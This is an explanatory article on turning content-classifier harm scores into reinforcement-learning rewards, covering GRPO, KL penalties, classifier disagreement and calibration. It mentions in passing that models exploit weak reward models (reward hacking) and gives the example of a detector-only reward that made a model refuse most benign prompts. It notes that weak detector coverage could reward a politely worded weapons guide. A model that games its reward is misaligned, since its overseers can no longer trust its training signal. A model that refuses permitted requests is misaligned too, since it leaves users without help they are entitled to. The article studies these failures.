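# How disagreement between content classifiers should shape the reward an AI is trained on

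## How harm detectors supply a training reward

A harm detector is a program that reads a text and returns either the likelihood that it is harmful or the name of a harm category, such as harassment or weapons advice. Websites use detectors to screen what people post, and chatbot companies use them to screen what their models write. Developers also use detectors to train language models. They run a detector on each answer a model writes, then adjust the model so that answers with low harm scores become more common. The detector's output then determines the reward, which is the number that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase.

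Detectors often disagree. Two detectors built by different teams from different examples can score the same answer at opposite ends of the scale, but the training software needs one number. A developer using a panel, meaning several detectors applied to the same answer, must decide how to handle the conflicting scores. The developer can average them, use the most alarming one, drop the answer from training or ask a person. This decision affects what the model learns to write, and the effect depends on what the training software does with the score.

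### One training step

In each training step, the model writes several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A detector takes the prompt and each answer and gives the answer a harm score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The reward is 1 minus that score. An optimisation program then slightly changes the model's internal weights to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The next step repeats the process with another prompt and the updated model.

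*ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for models that reason at length before answering, includes a run of this kind. Its detector is a guard model, a language model that replies to a text with the word "safe" or "unsafe". The software calculates the reward from the probabilities of the two words, not from the reply, by dividing the probability of "safe" by their sum. If "safe" has probability 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.2, the reward is 0.75 and the harm score 0.25. The model gets a separate reward for correctly marking off its reasoning from its answer.

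Other developers use a coarser reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of detectors for the Qwen models, describes one reward that is 1 if the detector labels both the reasoning and the final answer "Safe", and 0 otherwise.

### Scoring an answer against its group

A reward of 0.8 doesn't mean much alone. On a question about pasta it would be oddly low, and on a prompt written to provoke the model it might be the best answer of the lot. The software needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, gets one by training a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, for training on mathematics problems. The baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, with the answer itself included:

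advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example group of eight rewards, in which six answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, so each of the six gets an advantage of about +0.47, the answer at 0.6 gets −0.28, and the answer at 0 gets −2.56. If these were safety rewards, training would make the answer at 0.6 less likely, even though the detector rates it more likely safe than not, because its reward is below the group's mean. Every token in an answer also shares the same advantage (*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, 2026), so one alarming sentence in a long and otherwise useful reply lowers the probability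 of the whole reply.

Normalising rewards within a group of answers removes some disagreement between detectors. Suppose one detector scores every answer to a prompt exactly 0.1 higher than another does. Their raw scores differ, but they produce identical advantages, because the extra 0.1 also raises the group mean and cancels. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), which applies GRPO to safe text generation, presents this as a benefit of the method, since normalising within the group reduces the effect of a reward's scale and bias. Disagreement about which answers in the group are worse, and by how much relative to the rest, still affects the advantages. Normalisation helps less when a detector outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", because a small difference in strictness can move an answer across the threshold and change its reward from 1 to 0.

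Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the detector. If four of eight harmless answers get a reward of 0.99 and the other four get 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The difference of 0.01 may be pure noise, yet it produces advantages as large as a much bigger difference would.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. That is harmless if every answer was safe. It is a real problem if every answer was unsafe, because the formula has no way to distinguish the two cases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a safe-or-unsafe reward and found that half of their eight-answer groups were unsafe throughout. They also give the probability that a group contains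 both kinds of answer. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, and the group has G answers, it is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model answers safely one time in a hundred, only about 8% of eight-answer groups contain both safe and unsafe answers, the contrast it needs to learn from. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which would raise that share to about 47% but require eight times as much sampling. Chen and colleagues instead gave the model written safe answers to imitate alongside the rewards. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. Before training, the Qwen team had the model answer each prompt eight times and removed the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe.

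Graded scores produce fewer ties than yes-or-no verdicts. Zhang and colleagues compared the two using language models as judges of medical and scientific answers. Ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings, but the model trained on them scored higher in only 10 of 16 comparisons. The judges were grading general quality, so the result applies to harm detectors only by analogy, although ties arise the same way whatever the reward measures.

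### The pull towards the starting model

Left alone, this process can take a model a long way from where it began. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, explain why that is dangerous when the reward comes from an imperfect model: the trained model may drift to wherever the reward model is weak and collect reward there without behaving any better. The usual protection is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probabilities over the same possible answers. It is zero for identical models and grows as they part. Training then maximises

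average reward − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

where τ, a number that the developer picks, sets how strongly the penalty pulls. In *DeepSeekMath* the coefficient is 0.04, and *ThinkSafe* uses the same figure in its GRPO run. *ThinkSafe* also limits how far one update can go. Once an answer has become 20% likelier, or 20% less likely, than it was under the model that wrote it, pushing further in the same direction earns nothing more.

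Liu and colleagues give the exact solution of the penalised objective. The best attainable model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two equally good answers start out equally likely and a detector wrongly takes 0.5 off the reward of one, the other ends up about 1.6 times as likely when τ is 1, and about 148 times as likely when τ is 0.1. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so it won't reach exactly this solution, and its penalty weight of 0.04 is not comparable with these values of τ.) A heavier penalty (a larger τ) reduces the damage from wrong scores, but it reduces the benefit from correct ones in the same proportion.

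*AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for training models to solve mathematics problems with software tools, omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its errors increased as training went on. Those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty tied them to their own recent behaviour, so the result concerns stability more than drift from a starting point. For harm detectors, the reason to keep the penalty is mostly the one in the survey. A mathematics answer is right or wrong however unusual the route to it, but a detector's scores become less trustworthy as the answers grow less like its training text.

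### Maximum harm is minimum reward

The vocabulary here causes real confusion. Moderation engineers think in harm scores, and a cautious engineer blocks a message if any detector flags it, which amounts to acting on the maximum score. Researchers who work on reward models think in rewards, and their cautious option is the "minimum" or the "worst case". These are the same rule. Since each reward is 1 minus a harm score, the lowest reward in a panel always belongs to the detector with the highest harm score:

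minimum reward = 1 − maximum harm

The mean needs no such care, because the mean reward is just 1 minus the mean harm.

Some published rewards use a minimum. The Qwen reward is 1 only when the reasoning and the answer are both safe, so it is a minimum over two rewards, which engineers would call an any-flag rule. For harmless prompts, Chen and colleagues use the smaller of the safety reward and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty rewards. They do this to stop a useless refusal from scoring well on safety alone, so a minimum over rewards isn't always meant to make the model more cautious about harm. From here on, mean, maximum and minimum refer to harm scores unless rewards are specified.

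Suppose a user sends a borderline prompt, one that people might send for good or bad reasons. The model writes four answers, and three detectors, A, B and C, score each answer for harm.

| Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain helpful answer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Disputed answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Harmful answer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The detectors agree on three of these answers. On the disputed one, A and B give low harm scores and C gives a score close to certainty. The answer's harm is 0.40 by the mean, 0.90 by the maximum and 0.10 by the minimum, so the same answer earns a reward of 0.60, 0.10 or 0.90 respectively. The example doesn't show whether C has raised a false flag or is the only detector to catch real harm, and in practice a developer often doesn't know either.

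### A mistake in a filter and a mistake in a reward

A filter and a reward use the same score differently, so the moderation team's existing rule may not suit training. A filter checks a finished answer before it reaches the user and leaves the model unchanged. If C wrongly flags the disputed answer, the filter will block that harmless message and others like it, but engineers can see the blocked messages in the logs and change the threshold that afternoon.

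In training, the same false flag lowers the answer's reward, and the update makes similar answers rarer, on this prompt and probably on others like it. After enough repetitions, the model stops writing them. They then no longer appear in the logs for anyone to review, and switching off detector C won't bring them back without further training. When a detector misses a harmful answer in training, the reward can teach the model to produce more like it, whereas the same miss in a filter lets through only that answer.

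The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with their detector as the only reward and tested it on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. With the model's reasoning mode off, the share of safe answers, as measured by a different detector, rose from 64.7% to 100%, and refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the prompts were harmful, so most of the refusals were appropriate, but if that figure covers the whole test set, the model refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts. A filter could not have caused this, because filtering leaves the model itself unchanged. When the team used a second reward that also counted helpfulness and penalized refusals, refusals fell to 5.3% while the safe share stayed at 98.1%. The detector was therefore usable as part of a reward, and the excessive refusals came from using it as the only one.

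Some filters affect what a model learns. In *ThinkSafe*'s main method, the model writes its own training examples and a detector discards the unsafe ones. The model learns from whatever passes, so *ThinkSafe* lists the detector's misses as a limitation, since these errors could carry over into the trained model.

Training also changes which answers the detector sees next. A detector used only as a filter makes mistakes at a rate set by the traffic, but when its score is used as a reward, a mistake that favours an answer makes that answer more frequent. The detector then scores more and more text of the kind it gets wrong. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1* that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, a problem known as reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, they limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

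A developer can use detectors both in training and in a live filter, with different rules in each. Guo and colleagues rated their model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as considerably better with a separate risk control system around it. Speed matters more in a live filter because a user is waiting. The Qwen team therefore built a second detector that labels each token as the model writes it, since one that waits for the full answer is nearly useless for real-time monitoring. A panel of three slow detectors is practical in training, though with eight answers to a prompt it requires 24 detector runs per prompt in every step.

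## How far Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Llama Guard diverge

Research on harmful text often uses three detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Llama Guard. Each takes a text and returns numbers between 0 and 1, but their developers built them for different purposes, and one can flag a text that another does not.

### What each detector reads and returns

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It reads each comment without the surrounding conversation and returns a probability for each of six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective gives no overall verdict, so its users choose their own threshold. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE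 API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the tool's use in research, it scores only the first 501 characters of a text. A chatbot's answer is often several times that long, so a harmful sentence in its fourth paragraph might not affect a reward based on Perspective's scores.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for this kind of standalone tool and offers no direct help with switching to another.

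OpenAI's endpoint is a free online service that covers more kinds of harm. Its current model, omni-moderation-latest, accepts text and images, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide. A developer can submit existing text for scoring or request scores when generating an answer, in which case OpenAI scores both the user's input and the answer. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* lists 13 categories. Six are broad (hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity) and seven are narrower versions, such as instructions for self-harm. The service scores each category separately and flags the content if any score crosses its category's threshold.

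Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) made it by fine-tuning a language model on about 10,500 labelled exchanges between a user and a chatbot. It takes a written content policy, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it lists the hazard categories violated. The probability that its first word is "unsafe" serves as the harm score. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply counts as criminal planning, even though the reply contains no rude words that a comment filter could detect.

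The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and also handles images. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, Meta pruned a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and trained the result to classify harmful content. Its categories follow a hazard list from the non-profit MLCommons, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

### Harms outside a detector's categories

Perspective has no attribute for weapons, drugs or self-harm. To measure the effect of such gaps, Inan and colleagues ran all three detectors on exchanges they had held back from training. Their measure, average precision, is 1 for a detector that scores every harmful answer above every harmless one. A detector that scores at random gets roughly the share of harmful answers in the test. Based on the counts in their dataset, that share is about 0.08 for drugs and 0.03 for weapons.

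| Harm in the model's answer | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.835 | 0.725 | 0.558 |
| Criminal planning | 0.933 | 0.625 | 0.501 |
| Sexual content | 0.787 | 0.258 | 0.161 |
| Self-harm | 0.943 | 0.666 | 0.093 |
| Drugs and other controlled substances | 0.922 | 0.067 | 0.096 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.716 | 0.060 | 0.048 |

Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint did little or no better than chance at classifying content about drugs and weapons. An AI trained on either one's scores could therefore earn a high reward for a politely worded guide to making a gun.

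This test favoured Llama Guard, because the same team wrote the categories, labelled the test and trained the model on similar exchanges. On OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's endpoint scored slightly higher, at 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. The endpoint had only 11 categories in 2023. OpenAI has since added two for illicit activity, so the endpoint's figures for drugs and weapons are probably out of date. Perspective still has the same six attributes.

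### Answers that Perspective scored above 0.9

Llama Guard also passes some text that Perspective scores as highly toxic. In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) gathered 2,546 prompts from more than a million real chatbot conversations, using Perspective and another detector to pick those that drew the most toxic replies. They gave the prompts to language models and ran Llama Guard on 210 of the answers, each of which scored above 0.9 on at least one Perspective attribute. Llama Guard flagged 49 of them, and 68 when its categories were replaced with Perspective's definitions. If a developer set the reward to 1 minus a harm score, the 142 answers that still weren't flagged would earn less than 0.1 using the highest Perspective attribute and a full 1 using Llama Guard's label.

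Part of this gap exists because the tools have different purposes. One of the study's prompts asks for a sonnet in which a boy calls his older brother stupid. A faithful answer contains an insult, which Perspective measures but Llama Guard's own categories don't cover. When Llama Guard was given Perspective's definitions, though, it flagged only 19 of the 161 answers it had previously let through, so definitions don't explain the whole gap. Luong and colleagues read the answers themselves, found Llama Guard's verdicts "questionable", and wrote to its makers to check that they had set it up correctly.

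This study is more relevant than most because it uses real model answers, which are what a training reward has to score. But every answer in the sample had a high Perspective score, so the study doesn't measure how often Llama Guard flags an answer that Perspective passes, and its result can't be used as the disagreement rate on ordinary answers.

A newer experiment also found Llama Guard hard to redirect with a different content policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They ran Llama Guard 4 on the posts twice, first with its own categories and then with Bluesky's content policy in its prompt. They gave the same policy to the general-purpose Llama 4 Scout. The table shows the results for posts drawn at random. F1 combines the middle two columns and reaches 1 when a detector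 flags every harmful post and nothing else.

| Model and content policy | Posts flagged | Flags that were correct | Harmful posts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 11.5% | 9% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's | 7.5% | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's | 6.7% | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |

The last two rows give the fair comparison, because both models had the same instructions. Only 2.7% of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so the shares of harmful posts caught are based on fewer than 30 cases. However, Llama 4 also caught more than Llama Guard among 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. With Bluesky's content policy, Llama Guard caught 61% of the harmful posts in that set and Llama 4 caught 96%.

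Majumdar and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning on a fixed set of categories. Pruning, which removes part of the network, may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Social media posts with pictures are also very different from the chatbot exchanges that Meta built Llama Guard to judge. The result is therefore a reason for caution about swapping content policies in the prompt, but weak evidence of how well Llama Guard judges chatbot answers under its own categories.

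In the same study, two general-purpose models from different companies, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, usually chose the same label when both had Bluesky's full content policy. Many of their disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether crude language counts as rude or safe. A panel of general-purpose models that share one content policy may therefore disagree less than a panel of ready-made detectors, although these models, too, were judging posts rather than chatbot answers.

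### Scores for the same hateful text

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on sentences they had assembled from parts. They tested Perspective, the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models that rated each sentence for hate speech, but they did not test Llama Guard. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and usually a call to harm or exclude the group. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and positive and neutral ones brought the total to about 1.3 million.

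Mean scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. The mean for OpenAI's endpoint was between these, but its scores varied far more from sentence to sentence, and the middle half of them spanned three quarters of the scale. The standard deviation of scores across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

That last figure probably overstates how far the systems differ, because it seems to also include differences between sentences. Fasching and Lelkes single out "woke people" as a group on which the systems vary dramatically, but the seven mean scores for that group, which range from 0.417 to 0.943, have a standard deviation of only about 0.18.

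The gap between two detectors' scores can vary with the target of the hate, so adding a constant to one detector's scores wouldn't make them match the other's. On hate against Christians, OpenAI's endpoint averaged 0.814 and Perspective averaged 0.588. On hate against "woke people", Perspective scored higher, averaging 0.508 to the OpenAI endpoint's 0.417. Group-relative training cancels a difference that affects every answer to a prompt equally, but it wouldn't cancel this one if answers to the same prompt mentioned different people.

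Two classifiers can give a text the same score and still disagree on whether to flag it, because their thresholds differ. Fasching and Lelkes worked out from the data that OpenAI's endpoint flags hate at a score of about 0.40, while Mistral's does so only above 0.629. If both scored a text at 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it.

Template sentences let researchers change one word and hold everything else fixed. They can't show how often detectors disagree on natural text, which is less blunt and comes with context. They may also be unusually close to one system's training data. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes training on similar synthetic sentences, with a blank filled by either a demographic group or a harmless object such as a blanket.

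Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used four existing datasets instead. Between March and August 2024 they sent over five million queries to five commercial services, including Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint but not Llama Guard. Half of the texts in each dataset were hateful. Besides false flags and misses, they report a ranking score, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Each cell below gives OpenAI's result, then Perspective's.

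| Dataset | False flags | Misses | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long comments, explicit hate) | 17% / 3% | 26% / 21% | 0.87 / 0.97 |
| HateXplain (short texts, explicit hate) | 41% / 42% | 9% / 21% | 0.87 / 0.70 |
| SBIC (real texts, implied hate) | 9% / 22% | 53% / 55% | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| ToxiGen (partly machine-written, implied hate) | 6% / 1% | 33% / 75% | 0.87 / 0.83 |

On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts and OpenAI's endpoint missed a third. (OpenAI's accuracy in the same table, 70.3%, implies that it missed about 54%, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) The two classifiers are much closer in how well their scores rank hateful texts above harmless ones. Perspective usually scored the hateful texts higher, but most of its scores stayed under the threshold. Rewards based on the raw scores could therefore be fairly similar, even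 though filters based on the flags would behave very differently.

On HateXplain, by contrast, the ranking scores are 0.87 and 0.70, a gap that no change of threshold could close. Perspective did best on Civil Comments, the dataset closest to its original purpose and to Jigsaw's own labelling scheme.

The OpenAI figures describe a model that the company has since replaced. OpenAI's API reference lists the newer model as omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues had finished testing the month before that date. Neither audit compared the detectors' scores on several answers to the same prompt, as group-relative training does. No one has measured how often training on one detector would reinforce an answer that training on another would discourage.

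### False flags on harmless text

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) looked only at false flags. They audited all three products, as well as Google's moderation service and Anthropic's Claude, on about 544,000 short online texts and about 24,000 longer ones, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for young teenagers.

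OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard wrongly flagged harmless text at similar rates, about 20% each for the online texts and 3% and 6% respectively for the longer texts. But on the online texts, OpenAI's endpoint was worst on writing about non-Christian religions, which it wrongly flagged at 2.19 times its overall rate, while Llama Guard was worst on writing about white people, at 2.33 times. Perspective returns scores without flags, so it has no comparable rate, but it was the most even of the five systems across groups. Its worst result was for LGBT-related text, where the median score was 1.58 times the overall median.

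Proebsting and colleagues then read 50 mistakes per detector from each collection. For Perspective, these were harmless texts with very high scores. Among the online texts, 42 of OpenAI's 50 mistakes involved politics, compared with 26 of Llama Guard's and 6 of Perspective's. Perspective mostly reacted to coarse language, even when it insulted nobody. Among the longer texts, 29 of OpenAI's mistakes involved violence, while 34 of Llama Guard's fitted none of the researchers' categories and were often plain descriptions of a film or programme.

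The audit gives each detector's errors separately, so it doesn't show how often two detectors get the same text wrong. If two detectors each wrongly flag 20% of harmless texts, a panel that acts on a flag from either one will wrongly flag between 20% and 40% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. Plot summaries are closer than online comments to chatbot answers in length and style, but people wrote them for reference sites, and few would be hard cases for a moderator.

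Fasching and Lelkes found some of the widest gaps between classifiers on positive sentences. Sentences that praised a group but named it with an anti-Black slur scored 0.855 to 0.998 on Claude and 0.018 to 0.142 on OpenAI's endpoint. Praise for white nationalists averaged above 0.99 on Mistral's endpoint, 0.263 on Perspective and 0.02 on OpenAI's. It isn't obvious which scores are wrong, because that depends on whether a slur or a hateful group's name makes a positive sentence harmful.

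A detector can also give inconsistent results on slightly different versions of the same text. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective and two other services on texts with small, natural changes and found potential robustness gaps. Some of the disagreement between detectors on a single text may therefore be due to its exact wording.

### One detector as labeller, filter and judge

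For years many researchers avoided the problem of disagreement by using Perspective alone. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. In 29 of them, researchers used Perspective to filter training text for language models, and in 61 they used it to evaluate the models. Researchers also used its scores as labels to train new detectors or text generators, then graded the results with Perspective again.

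When the same classifier filters a model's training data and grades its output, nothing in the process exposes the classifier's mistakes. Perspective, for example, tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English. A developer who filters with it removes such text, and the model learns less of the dialect. The model may then get a better toxicity grade, partly because it writes less of what Perspective wrongly marks as toxic.

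The loop would be even tighter if the same detector also supplied the reward. Grading the model with a different detector, as the Qwen team did, protects against errors specific to one detector but not against errors that both share. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues inferred the loop from a reading of the literature and have not measured how much it distorted published results.

Perspective's scores also shifted over time, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on one version. The review cites a 2023 study that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text openings. About 10,000 of these went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. If an update like this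 happened during a training run, the reward for the same answer would change partway through, and the developer might never find out why.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues see the same risk in OpenAI's endpoint, since the name omni-moderation-latest can point to a new model at any time. OpenAI also lists the dated version, so a developer can keep using the same model for as long as the company offers it. Llama Guard carries less of this risk because Meta publishes the weights and anyone can keep a copy. Its classifications still depend on the content policy in the prompt, so a developer needs to save that text along with the model.

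Nobody outside Google can keep a copy of Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use those scores to compare a successor with the original, but a training reward needs scores for answers the model has just written.

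## Why detectors disagree, and how to estimate one probability of harm

In the earlier example, detectors A and B scored an answer's harm at 0.10 and 0.20, while detector C scored it at 0.90. Perhaps C covers a kind of harm that A and B don't, in which case only its score matters. C may instead score everything high, or have made a mistake. Or the detectors may follow content policies that differ on whether such an answer is harmful. The best estimate of harm is different in each case, so a developer needs to know why the detectors disagree before choosing a formula to combine their scores.

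### Four sources of disagreement

Some detectors have no category for a harm that others cover. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, has a content policy that covers only four types of harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four detectors and six general-purpose language models on about 200 texts from each of several public safety benchmarks. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful texts, including most of those from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 harm categories. When a detector has no category for a harm, its low score isn't evidence that the answer is harmless.

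Detectors also differ in their thresholds and scales. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave several detectors a conversation in which the user's message and the reply were each a single space. Llama Guard 2 gave a 99.2% probability that the reply was safe, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive, the stricter of two versions of another detector, gave 29.4%. Because the conversation had no content to judge, this gap of about 70 percentage points reflects each detector's general leaning. Different thresholds add to the disagreement when a developer uses flags instead of scores, as with the OpenAI and Mistral endpoints described earlier.

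Sometimes a detector is just wrong. One of the texts in Hu's test states that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The language models Gemma 2 and Mistral flagged it, and OLMo 2 did not. Another text is by someone who found it hard but freeing to come out to their parents, and here Mistral raised a false flag while Gemma 2 did not. A detector can even contradict itself. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of detectors' robustness to rewording, found that paraphrases with the same meaning reversed half of the confident "unsafe" verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. They reversed only 0.25% of its confident "safe" verdicts. (The figures for unsafe texts, such as 50.00% and 75.00%, suggest that there were few of them.)

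Careful people can also disagree about what is harmful. Suppose an answer tells a drug user how to lower the risk of an overdose. One content policy might classify this as health advice and another as help with illegal drugs, so two detectors could disagree even if each applied its own policy correctly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), disagreement among experts reflected their different frameworks and norms. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates disagreement over values from disagreement due to unclear wording, which a developer can fix by rewriting the policy. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because making a rule clearer often means choosing between values.

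### Finding the cause

A developer can remove these causes one at a time:

1. Match the detectors' harm categories.
2. Set aside any detector that doesn't cover the harm in question.
3. Calibrate the others on one set of human labels.
4. Measure agreement again.
5. Have several people label the answers that are still in dispute.

Matching categories takes more than renaming them. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), researchers combined nine safety datasets and reduced their categories to 15, for example by merging "hate speech" with "discrimination". Converting the old labels directly would have introduced errors, so they had three language models relabel every text and accepted a label only when all three agreed on the verdict and the categories. This settled 20,133 texts, and the researchers then turned to human experts.

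Hu took the simpler approach of reducing every label to safe or unsafe, as did Liu, Huang and colleagues. This makes detectors easy to compare, but it also makes a gap in a detector's coverage look like an ordinary miss. Hu partly addressed this by excluding one benchmark, on everyday moral judgements, from the detectors' results because it was outside their purpose. A developer can do the same for each harm category. On a drug question, Perspective's score should be treated as missing, not as 0. Developers often know which harm a training prompt is meant to test, so they can choose the detectors before the model answers.

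After calibration, which the next part explains, the developer needs to measure how much the detectors agree. Researchers often use a chance-corrected measure, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. This measure can mislead when harmful answers are rare. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two people agree on 90% of items and 95% of the items belong to one category. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so their corrected score is slightly below zero. Reporting agreement separately for harmful and harmless answers is safer.

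For group-relative training, the developer should also measure how well the detectors agree on the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

People can then sort the remaining disputes into mistakes and real differences of opinion. If five people independently give an answer the same label, the detectors that gave a different one were probably wrong. If the people split, the answer may be open to dispute or the content policy may be unclear. People should also label a random sample of the answers that all the detectors agree on, because the detectors can all make the same mistake.

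### Putting the scores on one scale

Once a detector is calibrated, its score can serve as a probability, so about 70% of the answers it scores 0.7 are harmful. The developer must calibrate every detector on the same set of human-labelled answers so that 0.7 means the same thing across the panel. Those answers should be new to the detectors, because a detector performs better on its training examples than on new text.

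Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(a × f + b))

Here f is the original score and p is the calibrated probability. Software finds the values of a and b that make the human labels most probable. Suppose detector C tends to score too high, and the best fit is a = −8 and b = 6. A score of 0.9 then becomes 0.77, and 0.5 becomes 0.12.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm, not that the relationship is S-shaped. The software sorts the labelled answers by score and finds the rising series of steps closest to the labels. Suppose six answers, from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means harmful. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the software averages them, which gives calibrated probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

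According to scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration*, isotonic regression performs at least as well as Platt scaling when there are more than about 1,000 examples. With fewer, it is more likely to fit noise in the data. Isotonic regression also creates ties, as with the two answers at 0.5, and tied answers get the same advantage in group-relative training. Platt scaling keeps every difference in rank, so it may be the better choice for a reward even when there are enough labels for either method.

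A third method, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number. It converts the score to log-odds, divides by a temperature T and converts the result back. At T = 6, a harm score of 0.99 becomes 0.68. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident. Their best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so this method can't correct a detector that is too strict or too lenient. Llama 3.1, for example, wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts in Hu's test, and it would flag the same ones after temperature scaling. Platt scaling can move the threshold because b shifts the curve.

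Calibration can't make an uninformative detector useful. If a detector's scores are unrelated to the labels, the best fit is a flat line at the overall share of harmful answers. A flat line for one category therefore suggests that the detector doesn't cover that category, even if its documentation lists it.

Calibration can also fail when the answers come from a different model or dataset. Liu, Huang and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy, on answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training. Llama Guard 2's error was 5.8% on answers from the model Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. They also fitted a temperature for each of nine detectors on a set of short user prompts and applied it to model answers from other datasets. This reduced the average error for eight of the nine, but by 3.3 percentage points at most.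 Hu's improvement was much larger, partly because Hu fitted each temperature on one half of a collection and tested it on the other half. Hu also used different systems, which may explain some of the difference.

A developer should therefore calibrate on the trained model's own answers and repeat the process as training changes them.

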